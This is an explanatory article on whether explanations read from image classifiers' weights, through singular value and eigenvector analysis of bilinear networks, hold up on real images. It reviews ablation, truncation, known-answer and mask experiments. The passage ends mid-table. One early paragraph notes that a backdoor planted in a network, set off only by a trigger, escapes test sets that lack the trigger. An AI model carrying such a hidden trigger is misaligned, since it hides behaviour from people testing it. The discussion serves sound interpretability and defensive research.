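# Do explanations read from an image classifier's weights hold up when tested on images?

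## What it means to explain a classifier from its weights

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a set of garments. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using numbers learned from labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

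Some researchers use weight-space spectral analysis to take the first of these steps without running the network on any images. They split the network's weight matrices into a few strong directions, rank them by strength, and treat the strongest as the patterns the classifier has learned. This analysis alone does not show whether the classifier relies on those directions when it processes real images.

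### From pixels to class scores

A grey-scale picture is stored as a grid of brightness values. Farhadi and Pratt (2025), in a lecture for a University of Washington course, use a picture of only four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. The classifier has a matrix with one row for each class and one column for each pixel. The cat row is 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. Multiplying each pixel by the number in its column and adding the results gives 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4 = −97.9. A constant for the class, called the bias, adds 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. The dog score, calculated the same way, is 437.9, and the ship score falls between the two. The classifier labels the picture "dog" because that class has the highest score.

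Practical classifiers stack many such steps, called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own matrix and passes on the result. Layers are separated by a nonlinear operation, often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without this operation, the stack would be equivalent to a single matrix. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the picture. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to read image classifiers in this way. It focuses on the matrices because they contain what the network has learned, while operations such as the ReLU are set by the architecture.

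The weights are the numbers in the matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every picture. Activations are the numbers a layer produces for a particular picture, so they change from one picture to the next. In the four-pixel example, 2.0 is a weight and −96.8 is an activation. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort interpretability research into activation-based methods, which study how a model responds to inputs, and weight-based methods, which inspect the matrices directly.

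The choice of pictures affects what an analyst finds in a network's activations, which are the more obvious thing to study because they show the network at work. Gentile and colleagues, who study CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, object that explanations built from activations inherit the biases of the image collection used. Sharkey and colleagues report that human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in BERT, a language model, depending on which collection of text supplied the examples.

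A collection of test images can also leave things out. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) give the example of backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a network that only a particular trigger sets off. A test set without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor, however large the set is. They therefore want comparisons between networks to depend on the models rather than on sampled data. The weights determine how the network responds to the trigger even if nobody tests it, but the backdoor may still be hard to find in them.

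### Directions

The cat row of the four-pixel classifier has one entry for each pixel, so one can draw it as a picture too. Farhadi and Pratt call it the cat template. One can also treat the row as an arrow in four-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel. Multiplying and adding, as above, measures how far the input picture extends along that arrow.

A direction, in this sense, is a vector in a layer's input or output space that stands for one pattern the layer may respond to or produce. It need not line up with any single pixel or neuron (one entry in a layer's output). Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers began by studying neurons one at a time and found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of thing. Combinations of neurons looked more promising. Since then, the working assumption has been the linear representation hypothesis, under which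 a network encodes a concept as a direction and the concept's intensity as the distance along it. There is decent support for this hypothesis for some concepts, but in at least some models it does not hold for all of them.

### One matrix worked by hand

A layer has infinitely many input directions, so the analyst needs a way to choose a few. For example, a layer with two input pixel values, x and y, and a weight matrix W with rows (1, 3) and (3, 1) has outputs x + 3y and 3x + y.

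The input (1, 1) gives (4, 4), which points the same way and is four times as long. The input (1, −1) gives (−2, 2), which points the opposite way and is twice as long. A pixel cannot have negative brightness, but (1, −1) can represent a change to a picture that makes the first pixel brighter and the second darker. Every other input is a mixture of these two, so the two directions and their factors, 4 and −2, describe the layer completely. For example, the picture (6, 4) is five times (1, 1) plus (1, −1), so the output is five times (4, 4) plus (−2, 2), or (18, 22).

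The eigenvectors of a matrix are the directions it only rescales, and its eigenvalues are the scaling factors, here 4 and −2. The eigenvalues can be found by solving (1 − λ)² − 3² = 0 for λ. By convention each eigenvector has length one, so (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71). W is symmetric, meaning that its rows are the same as its columns, and a symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

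Most weight matrices are not symmetric, or even square. The four-pixel classifier turns four numbers into three, so its output can't point in the same direction as its input. The singular value decomposition instead uses pairs of directions, an input direction v and an output direction u, with Wv = σu. The vectors v and u, called singular vectors, have length one, and the factor σ, called a singular value, is never negative. The two-pixel matrix has singular values 4 and 2. The minus sign is now part of the output direction, so (1, −1) pairs with (−1, 1).

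The two decompositions are closely related. Multiplying the transpose of W by W gives the weight Gram matrix, which is always symmetric. Its eigenvectors are the input singular vectors of W, and its eigenvalues are the squares of W's singular values. In the example, the Gram matrix has rows (10, 6) and (6, 10) and eigenvalues 16 and 4. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) chose bilinear classifiers for *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* because each class score in these networks has its own symmetric matrix.

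A singular value is the length of a matrix's output when the input is the corresponding right singular vector, which has length one. The top singular value is the greatest length the output can have for any input of length one. A singular value is large only in comparison with the other singular values of the same matrix, or with those of a matrix of random numbers. It can't be judged on an absolute scale, because doubling all the weights and biases in one layer of a ReLU network and halving the weights in the next doubles the first layer's singular values but leaves every class score unchanged.

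Praggastis and colleagues take the singular vectors with the largest singular values to identify the network's most important features. Gentile and colleagues are more cautious. They treat each pair of singular vectors in CLIP as a pattern that a component detects and a pattern that it outputs, but add in a footnote that a pair's actual contribution also depends on how well the inputs align with the first pattern.

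### Three claims in one

Suppose an analyst decomposes the two-pixel matrix, finds that the top direction is (1, 1) with a factor of 4, and reports that the layer mainly detects overall brightness. The analyst is claiming that this direction matters to the classifier's output, that real images vary along it, and that it represents brightness. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

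The direction may have no effect on the output. Suppose the next layer computes the class score by subtracting the second output from the first. The score is then (x + 3y) − (3x + y) = 2y − 2x, which doesn't change when both pixels brighten by the same amount. "Brightness" is still the right name for (1, 1), and the images may well differ in brightness, but the score depends only on the weaker direction in the matrix and not on (1, 1), the strongest.

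If the next layer adds the outputs instead, the score is 4x + 4y and depends only on total brightness. Suppose every picture has also been adjusted to the same total brightness, as with (5, 5), (6, 4) and (4, 6). A change along (1, 1) would change the score a lot, but no two pictures differ in that direction. The direction therefore adds the same amount to every picture's score and cannot help tell the pictures apart.

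The name given to a direction can be wrong even when the direction is active and influential. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An analyst who found a direction that varied across photographs of fish and raised the "fish" score might reasonably call it a fish detector when it in fact detected fingers.

The arithmetic above shows only that the directions with the largest singular values or eigenvalues need not meet all three criteria. Training might still produce networks in which size, influence and variation go together, so one has to measure whether these directions meet the criteria in a real classifier, on the images it actually receives.

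### The checks

Ablation means removing a direction or component and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. For example, a researcher might subtract the part of every activation that lies along a direction, run the test images again and compare the accuracy. A large drop is good evidence that the classifier was using the direction on those images. A small drop is harder to interpret, because networks can often reach the same answer in several ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives in the field, cites cases where ablation changed little because redundant pathways compensated.

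Truncation instead means keeping only the directions with the largest singular values or eigenvalues and measuring how much accuracy remains. Cutting the two-pixel matrix down to its top direction leaves rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). This is the closest matrix to W that can be built from a single pair of directions, but it turns (5, 5), (6, 4) and (4, 6) into the same output, (20, 20), so a good approximation of the matrix can be useless as a classifier.

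Input sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input moves slightly along a direction, averaged over real inputs. The standard tool for measuring it is the average gradient outer product (AGOP), which *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines for a network together with its data. Each image has a gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to every input number. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix, and the AGOP is the average of these matrices over the images. Its top eigenvectors are the directions of greatest average sensitivity. The score 2y − 2x has gradient (−2, 2) at every picture, so its average squared slope is 0 along (1, 1) and 8 along (1, −1). Ranking these directions by singular value gives the opposite order.

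*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes a conjecture called the Neural Feature Ansatz, which says that a trained network's weight Gram matrix should be proportional to the influence that different parts of the input space have on the output. If this were reliably true, we could read the output's sensitivity to each input direction from the weights alone, but not how far real images spread along that direction.

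For a few classifiers, researchers can check an explanation against a known answer. They train a network on a rule chosen in advance, or write the weights by hand, and then check whether the decomposition recovers the rule. Pearce and colleagues did this with a network that labels handwritten digits by their resemblance to one particular image. This is the most direct test of whether a direction means what the analyst thinks it means, though a network built around one simple rule may be easier to interpret than an ordinary one.

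Random controls test the method. The researcher runs the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights, or compares the chosen direction with a random one of equal size. If the results look just as convincing, the original result is weak evidence for the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs. The paper lists several popular interpretability methods that yield plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

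### Where researchers stand

Pearce and colleagues hold that one can use only a network's weights, and no inputs, to decompose it into interpretable parts that matter to its function, at least if the network was built to suit the analysis. Their evidence on images comes from small classifiers of digits and clothing.

The opposing view is that large weights mislead anyone who does not know what the data look like. Much of the argument for this view comes from outside vision. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study networks that pack more patterns into a layer than the layer has dimensions. This packing creates interference weights, which are connections that look meaningful but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour on its data.

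Some researchers take a middle position: they still want to explain the weights but use data to decide which ones count. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores each connection by its effect on the model's predictions over the training text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes using ablation to split a language model's weights into components, requiring that any combination of the unnecessary components can be removed.

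## The case for weights alone: small bilinear classifiers

Pearce and colleagues make the strongest case for explaining an image classifier without running it, but their approach requires changing the classifier. They see the nonlinear operation between layers, such as the ReLU, as the main obstacle. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a row of weights that contributes fully for one picture may contribute nothing for the next. *Bilinear Decomposition*, a plain-language account of the same work by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, explains that nobody can work out a ReLU's output without an input.

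They therefore use a layer with no such operation, so one formula in the weights gives the layer's effect on any picture. Lee Sharkey, a co-author, had proposed these layers in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), arguing that they perform well in language models and are much easier to analyse than ordinary layers.

### The bilinear layer

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V. It applies each of them to the same picture p and multiplies the two results entry by entry, for which the symbol is ⊙:

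g(p) = (Wp) ⊙ (Vp)

Each half is linear, but their product is quadratic, so doubling the brightness of the picture quadruples the output. The network can therefore learn rules that a single matrix cannot express.

The bilinear layer is a gated linear unit, a common component of language models, without the nonlinear function usually applied to one of its two halves. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, measured how leaving out that function affects accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two standard collections used for nearly all the evidence in this area. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Fashion-MNIST has the same number of images, but of garments and shoes. Over five training runs, the bilinear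 classifier averaged 97.8% on MNIST, level with the alternatives, and 84.6% on Fashion-MNIST, about two points behind the best gated layers.

### From weights to patterns

Each output of the layer depends on one row of W, which we can call a, and the matching row of V, which we can call b. The layer multiplies each row by the picture p, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the two sums to get (a·p)(b·p).

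The two-pixel layer from earlier had rows (1, 3) and (3, 1). In a bilinear layer, the first could be a row a of W and the second a row b of V. For pixel values x and y, the output is then (x + 3y)(3x + y), or 3x² + 10xy + 3y². Every term multiplies two pixels, or one pixel by itself, and the weights determine its coefficient. The interaction matrix records these coefficients. Its entry in row i and column j is the ith entry of a times the jth entry of b, which gives rows (3, 1) and (9, 3). The 1 and the 9 both apply to xy, so they add up to its coefficient of 10.

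In this matrix, the 1 multiplies xy and the 9 multiplies yx. These products are equal, so only the sum of the two entries, 10, affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average, 5, gives the symmetric matrix with rows (3, 5) and (5, 3), which produces the same output for every picture.

The same step works for any square matrix B, which is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(B + Bᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(B − Bᵀ), where ᵀ marks the transpose. A contributes the single number pᵀAp to the output. Transposing a single number leaves it unchanged, but transposing A reverses its sign, so pᵀAp equals −pᵀAp and must be zero.

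A class score is a weighted sum of all the layer's outputs. Pearce and colleagues add up the symmetric interaction matrices with the same weights, which gives one matrix Q for each class: one for "0", one for "1" and so on. A sum of symmetric matrices is symmetric, so Q has real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another. Writing Q in terms of them turns the class score into

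score = λ₁(v₁·p)² + λ₂(v₂·p)² + …

Each eigenvector contributes its eigenvalue times the square of its dot product with the picture, and the score is the sum of these contributions. In the two-pixel example, the eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 8, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −2. For the picture (6, 4), the first contributes 8 × 50 = 400 and the second contributes −2 × 2 = −4. The total is 396, which matches the original layer's output of 18 × 22.

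The classifiers in the study are larger but have the same form. A first matrix, the embedding, turns the 784 pixels into 512 numbers. The bilinear layer processes these, and a final matrix produces ten class scores. Each digit therefore has 512 eigenvectors, which the researchers map back through the embedding and draw as 28-by-28 pixel patterns. The eigenvectors all have length one, but the pixel patterns can differ in length, so an eigenvalue alone doesn't measure how strongly a pattern affects the score.

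The square in the formula matters for naming these patterns because it lets one eigenvector stand for two quite different shapes. Reversing the sign of an eigenvector changes v·p to −v·p and leaves the square the same. The drawings show positive entries in blue and negative ones in red, so the opposite colouring would be just as correct. An image that fills only the blue region or only the red region produces a large value, while an image that fills both produces a small one because the two cancel. The eigenvalue's sign determines whether the pattern raises or lowers the class score.

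### What an exact rewriting guarantees

If the analyst keeps all the eigenvectors, the formula gives the classifier's score for any picture, including those nobody has collected. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, a workshop paper that preceded the full study, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) count this as an advantage over sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, learn a large set of directions from a network's activations, so their results depend on the data and leave part of the activations unexplained. The eigenvector formula also has no cross-terms, so each eigenvector adds its own amount to the score regardless of the others.

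Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the weights left out of an explanation to prove limits on a layer's output. For one layer, dropping some of the eigenvectors changes the score by at most the largest dropped eigenvalue, ignoring its sign, times the squared length of the input. If we drop the weaker direction in the two-pixel example, the score for (6, 4) changes by at most 2 × (36 + 16) = 104. The actual error is 4, because (6, 4) lies almost entirely along the other direction. We can therefore prove the limit without images, but we have to know where the images lie to tell how much it overstates the error.

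The eigenvectors describe the layer exactly, but that alone does not make them a good explanation. The original W and V are also exact, and nobody finds them easy to read. The eigenvectors would be a better explanation if a few of them accounted for most of the layer's computation and people could recognise what those few represent. Both conditions have to be tested by experiment.

### What the patterns look like

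The researchers first inspected the eigenvectors as images. On MNIST, the top positive eigenvector for each digit shows either a stroke typical of that digit or something like the whole digit. On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors mark particular edges, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. Only a small fraction of each digit's 512 eigenvalues are large enough to matter much.

For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors, which Pearce and colleagues find "somewhat less intuitive", respond to signs that the picture is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

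For the digit 5, the largest positive eigenvalue is 0.14 and the largest negative one is −0.18. The study also gives eigenvalues for 2, 4 and 6, which have the same imbalance. For 4, the values are 0.15 and −0.22. The direction with the largest absolute eigenvalue is therefore negative for all four digits. But the drawings that best support the method, with one clean stroke or digit per class, show the strongest positive directions.

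An example from the study suggests that the negative directions can decide a classification. One test image is a badly drawn 5. Its positive contributions to the scores for 5, 6 and 8 are about equal, and the classifier gets it right because the negative eigenvectors for 6 and 8 pull those scores down further. The classifier gets a second image wrong, a 2 that looks rather like a 7, because its flat top and steep slanted stroke match the top eigenvector for 7 better than the patterns for 2. The negative eigenvectors hardly matter in that case. These are two chosen examples, and working them out required running the images through the classifier.

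Looking at the drawings tests only whether the name given to a direction is right. It is a weak test because the person judging already knows which class the drawing belongs to. The study did not compare the drawings with those from an untrained network, which would show how much evidence a recognisable shape provides.

In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1. All three were 4s. The researchers expect the top negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines across the middle of the picture, to cancel this effect, so that a 4 does not get a high score for "1". The classifier works, but an analyst who called the positive eigenvector a detector of 1s would have misdescribed it. The researchers discovered this problem by looking at images.

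### The effect of noise in training

The drawings also depend heavily on the classifier's training. Pearce and colleagues trained five versions, one without noise and four with increasing amounts of random noise added to the training images. Treated as a vector, the average digit has a length of about 0.3. The strongest noise had a length of 1, enough to distort a digit badly but leave it discernible. Test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, then 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2% as the noise increased.

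The eigenvectors changed far more than the accuracy. Without noise, the top eigenvectors put large weights on stray pixels near the edge of the picture, but they came to look like digits as more noise was added. The researchers interpret the weights on stray pixels as overfitting, meaning that the network has learned accidents of its training images. They present spotting overfitting in the weights as one of the method's uses.

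This is good evidence that the eigenvectors reflect something the network has learned. It also bears on whether real images vary along the strong directions. The outer pixels are dark in most images, and a large weight on a dark pixel adds nothing to a score. The top eigenvectors of the classifier trained without noise therefore emphasize pixels that seldom affect the score.

Few of the other training methods helped. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had little effect even at high rates. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels smoothed the patterns, but it also smoothed the overfitted patches and split single strokes across several eigenvectors at different positions. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrank the long tail of small eigenvalues without changing the eigenvectors much.

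The study is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of eigenvectors that matter. According to the main text, more noise concentrates the eigenvalues in fewer directions. According to an appendix, which measures this over a range of settings, noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. The appendix is probably more reliable because it separates the effects of noise and weight decay. If so, noise makes each pattern easier to recognise but increases the number of patterns the analyst has to read.

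In the workshop paper, a classifier trained with both noise and weight decay performed the same as one trained with neither, and its eigenvectors were much cleaner. Evidently, many different sets of weights can classify equally well, and training can steer the network towards a set that people can read. This is encouraging for anyone building a classifier to be readable, but it also means that illegible eigenvectors may be weak evidence of how well a finished network works.

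### Similar directions in every run

Training starts from random weights, so a pattern in one classifier's weights might be an accident of its starting point. Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers of six sizes, with between 30 and 1,000 dimensions, five times each. They compared eigenvectors of the same rank across runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity for the top eigenvector was between 0.8 and 0.9 at each size, and was generally higher for larger classifiers.

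Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so this is strong agreement. The agreement is weaker when the classifiers differ in size. The workshop paper matched the eigenvectors of a 300-dimensional classifier with their closest counterparts in other classifiers, and found similarities of about 0.9 at the same size but only 0.5 to 0.6 in a 30-dimensional classifier. The researchers point out that patterns with a similarity in this lower range can still look alike.

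Abohwo and Mosen provide some outside support. They followed the same procedure with a modified gated layer and compared its eigenvectors with a bilinear layer's. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95, averaged over five runs, and none fell below 0.5.

This evidence rules out the possibility that the direction is a product of chance. An error that comes from the training images could still recur in every run, because every run uses the same images. The evidence also doesn't directly test whether the direction affects the output, whether images vary along it or whether its name is right.

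### Keeping only a few eigenvectors

Truncation is a more demanding test. The researchers ranked each digit's eigenvectors by the size of the eigenvalue, without using any images, deleted all but the top few, and measured accuracy on real digits. In the workshop paper, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit out of 300 lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors.

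In the full study, Pearce and colleagues repeated the test on all six sizes of classifier and found similar results. They reported an accuracy loss of 0.01% from keeping only a handful of eigenvectors, which would be one image in a test set of 10,000. The lowest mark on their graph is 0.1%, so it is safer to conclude only that the loss is well under 1%.

This is the study's best evidence that the strong directions matter to the output on real images. It also shows that the images vary along at least some of these directions, since the truncated classifier can use only them to tell digits apart.

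The test shows that ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits, a hundred directions in all, are sufficient together, but not how much any one of them contributes. A classifier could also lose much of what it had learned and still label most of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues chose photographs of house numbers for one of their experiments partly because linear models can solve MNIST but not the house numbers. Nor does the test show what the directions mean, because the accuracy would be the same whatever names the analyst gave them.

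### Recovering a hidden rule

For their known-answer test, Pearce and colleagues used a public challenge that Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set in February 2023. Casper invented a rule that sorts MNIST images into two groups, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and invited others to work out the rule by studying the network. He gave one image, a handwritten 1, as a hint.

In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) describe the winning solution, which relied on images throughout. They ran the dataset through the network, plotted the activations of a 200-neuron layer, and found that the points formed a V. They then generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron. Many looked like a 1, and many like a photographic negative of a 1. When they placed the hint image on the plot, it sat at the far end of one arm of the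 V, and its negative matched the direction of the other arm.

They concluded that 48 neurons respond to images resembling the hint, 31 respond to images resembling its negative, and the remaining 121 do nothing. The network outputs "yes" if either group is active enough. This rule matched the network's own labels on 96.2% of images. They also checked it by ablation. Disabling the 48 neurons reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images that resembled the hint and barely changed it on images that resembled the negative, while disabling the 31 did the reverse.

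Pearce and colleagues wanted to find the rule without the dataset, the activations or the hint. Their method does not work on Casper's convolutional network, so they trained a bilinear classifier on the same task. Only the difference between the "true" and "false" scores affects the answer, so they subtracted one interaction matrix from the other and decomposed the result. One eigenvalue, 0.19, was much larger than the others, and the next largest in magnitude were −0.04, −0.02 and 0.02.

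The eigenvector with the large eigenvalue shows the target image in blue and its surroundings in red. A picture close to the target fills the blue region, and a picture close to its negative fills the red region. Both get a large positive score because the match with the eigenvector is squared. The researchers report that this one eigenvector is enough to do the task. The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues fit quirks of the training images and disappear when training discourages overfitting more strongly.

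Accounts of the rule differ slightly. Pearce and colleagues describe it as high cosine similarity to the target or to its negative. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper says he used the L1 distance, the sum of the differences in brightness at every pixel, and counted small and large distances from the target as "yes" and medium ones as "no". The discrepancy is less serious than it looks. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule multiplies each pixel by the target's brightness there minus one half, then adds up the results. If every pixel is fully black or fully white, the L1 distance is a constant minus twice this sum, so a medium distance corresponds to a medium sum.

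The sum, s, also helps to explain why this task needed biases, which the researchers left out of their other image classifiers. In Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's version, the answer is "no" when s lies between −17,305 and −7,762 and "yes" on either side. A suitable score is (s + 12,500)² minus a constant. This score is lowest near the middle of the "no" range, at about −12,500, and rises in both directions. Multiplying it out gives s², a multiple of s and a fixed number. A bilinear layer without biases can produce s² but has no direct way to produce the other two terms.

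Adding biases b and c to the two halves of the layer supplies what is missing:

(Wp + b) ⊙ (Vp + c) = Wp ⊙ Vp + (c ⊙ Wp + b ⊙ Vp) + b ⊙ c

The first term involves pairs of pixels, the bracket involves single pixels, and the last term is constant. The decomposition still works because we can add an extra "pixel" that always equals 1 to every picture and treat the biases as its weights. Pearce and colleagues found that, without biases, the classifier relied on quadratic patterns that held in the training images but generalised poorly. They add that training often fails to make good use of biases even when the layer has them.

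This experiment is the clearest evidence that a direction read from the weights means what the analyst thinks it means. It is also evidence that the direction drives the output, since one eigenvector is enough to perform the whole task. But the test suits the method unusually well, because the rule compares each picture with a single template and treats the template and its negative alike, as a squared eigenvector does. The researchers also knew the answer beforehand. Casper regrets giving the hint because it let one person find the rule by playing with the model, without analyzing its internals.

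Casper's second challenge used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and pairs of numbers instead of images. The rule to be recovered was made of several unrelated pieces. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it. Casper thinks the network had learned to fill in answers from nearby examples. If image classifiers sometimes do the same, there may be no compact rule for an eigenvector to reveal.

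### Changing the input

In their last image experiment, Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to interfere with the classifier. They built a mask, a faint pattern to lay over any picture, from the weights alone and without running the network. The mask was designed to activate one chosen eigenvector but not other strong ones. If that eigenvector drives the score for "3", adding the mask to pictures of other digits should make the classifier classify them as 3s.

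The researchers averaged the results over masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3. These masks lowered accuracy significantly more than shuffled masks, which have the same pixel values in random positions, and they led the classifier to label more images "3". The effect appeared even though the researchers had trained the classifier with noise, which ought to make it harder to mislead. The shuffled masks are a fair control for the mask's overall strength but a weaker one for its shape, because shuffling breaks up any smooth regions. A smooth pattern unrelated to the digit 3 might have lowered accuracy more than scattered dots did.

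Applying a mask tests by direct intervention whether a direction affects the output, so it is better evidence than a drawing. It doesn't test whether real images vary along that direction, because the experimenter supplies the variation. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers used a classifier trained without noise and confined the mask to pixels at the outer edge of the picture that are active in fewer than 1% of images. These masks also worked better than shuffled ones. The edge pixels therefore have considerable influence on the output, but they contribute nothing to the classification of most ordinary digits because they are dark in those images.

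The masks also make directions harder to name. The eigenvector for the digit 3 looks like a 3, but the mask built from it does not, because the mask has to avoid activating other eigenvectors that overlap with this one. Removing the overlap also removes the resemblance. A drawing of an eigenvector shows one kind of picture that would activate it strongly. Many other pictures would also activate it, including some that look nothing like the drawing.

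### The limits its authors acknowledge

Using the method requires choosing which output to explain. In a small classifier the choice is easy, because each class has its own score. In deeper networks, Pearce and colleagues take their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn them from data, so the analysis no longer relies on weights alone. They also describe a way to find output directions when none are available, by arranging all the interaction matrices into one large matrix and taking its singular value decomposition. On MNIST, the strongest output direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which contain a long vertical stroke, from digits dominated by a horizontal stroke, mainly 5. The second separated digits by the slant of the top stroke. They found these directions no easier to interpret than the patterns for individual digits, and the weaker directions were harder to describe.

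The network also has to contain bilinear layers, which *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) calls "an unconventional design choice".

An eigenvector does not necessarily have a single meaning. In the workshop paper, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 shows a 1 with one slant in blue and a 1 with a different slant in red. The researchers expect this problem to be worse in other settings, such as one where every digit occupies only one quarter of the picture. They suggest that a single eigenvector would then probably combine unrelated shapes from all four quarters, since no picture would contain more than one of them.

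Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to one another, but the patterns a network has learned need not be, so one pattern may be divided among several eigenvectors. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, one can rotate their eigenvectors together, keeping them at right angles, without changing any picture's score, so the individual drawings are arbitrary. The second and third positive eigenvalues for the digit 5 are 0.11 and 0.10, close enough that a small change in the weights could alter both drawings considerably. The workshop paper suggests that some eigenvectors may make sense only in combination with others that tend to be active at the same time. Identifying those combinations requires running the classifier on images.

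## Extending the method to deeper and conventional networks

The evidence so far comes from classifiers with a single bilinear layer, which few people would choose for practical work. Researchers have since applied weight-space spectral analysis to several deeper or more conventional networks. The analysis covers less of a network's computation as the design moves further from the original. It covers all of the computation in a stack of bilinear layers, but only one matrix in each of 64 attention heads in CLIP.

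### Stacks of bilinear layers

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) built deep classifiers from bilinear layers alone. Their design, the χ-net, passes the input through an embedding matrix, a stack of bilinear layers, and a final matrix that produces the class scores. The first bilinear layer multiplies pairs of inputs. The second multiplies pairs of those products, so its outputs can contain products of four inputs, and a third layer's outputs can contain products of eight. They also feed each layer a constant 1, which supplied the missing terms in Casper's task. Without it, the network could express only the highest-degree products, and real problems often depend on products of fewer inputs.

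The weights still determine every coefficient of the resulting polynomial, but there are too many coefficients to write down. For a network with three bilinear layers and 256 inputs to the first, the full table for one class has 256⁸ entries, or more than 10¹⁹. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that this table factors into small local tables, one for each layer, linked in a tree. An analyst can therefore work on the small tables and still take the whole network into account.

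Dooms and colleagues do this with an algorithm they call ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. It uses only the weights.

Orthogonalisation works upwards from the pixels. It splits each layer into a factor whose rows are perpendicular and have length one, and a remainder that holds all the stretching. It leaves the first factor in place and multiplies the remainder into the next layer twice, once for each copy of the input that a bilinear layer receives. This keeps the class scores the same and moves all the stretching into the final matrix.

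Diagonalisation works back down from the class scores. At each connection between layers, the algorithm computes a Gram matrix for the whole part of the network between that connection and the output. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions at that connection, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly its direction affects the class scores.

Truncation keeps only the top few eigenvectors at each connection. The paper proves a limit on the resulting error as a share of the overall size of the network's coefficients, but leaves a limit on the classification loss for future work.

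A linear network with two pixels shows why it helps to look at the layers together. Suppose the first layer multiplies pixel x by 10 and leaves pixel y unchanged, and the next layer adds 0.1 times the scaled x to 5 times y. The class score is x + 5y. A singular value decomposition of the first layer alone ranks x first, with a singular value of 10, and y second, with a singular value of 1. If we keep only the top direction, the score becomes x, and we lose the 5y term, which has the larger weight.

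ODT moves the factors 10 and 1 into the next layer, whose weights become 1 and 5. The Gram matrix then has rows (1, 5) and (5, 25), with eigenvalues 26 and 0. The top eigenvector is (0.20, 0.98), which points almost entirely along y. Keeping only that direction leaves the score unchanged.

### What the whole-network method found

The researchers tested ODT on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that they converted to greyscale. A purely linear model reaches only 23% accuracy on it. Their χ-net, which had three bilinear layers and 256 dimensions at each connection, reached about 85% test accuracy. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. If the cuts were spread evenly, each connection would keep about 77 dimensions after the first reduction and 26 after the second.

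They also computed an effective dimension for each connection, which is a count of its directions that gives weak ones little weight. They computed it once using the singular value decomposition (SVD) of each layer by itself and once using ODT.

| Connection | Layer-by-layer SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
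| Layer 3 to class scores | 229.2 | 5.7 |

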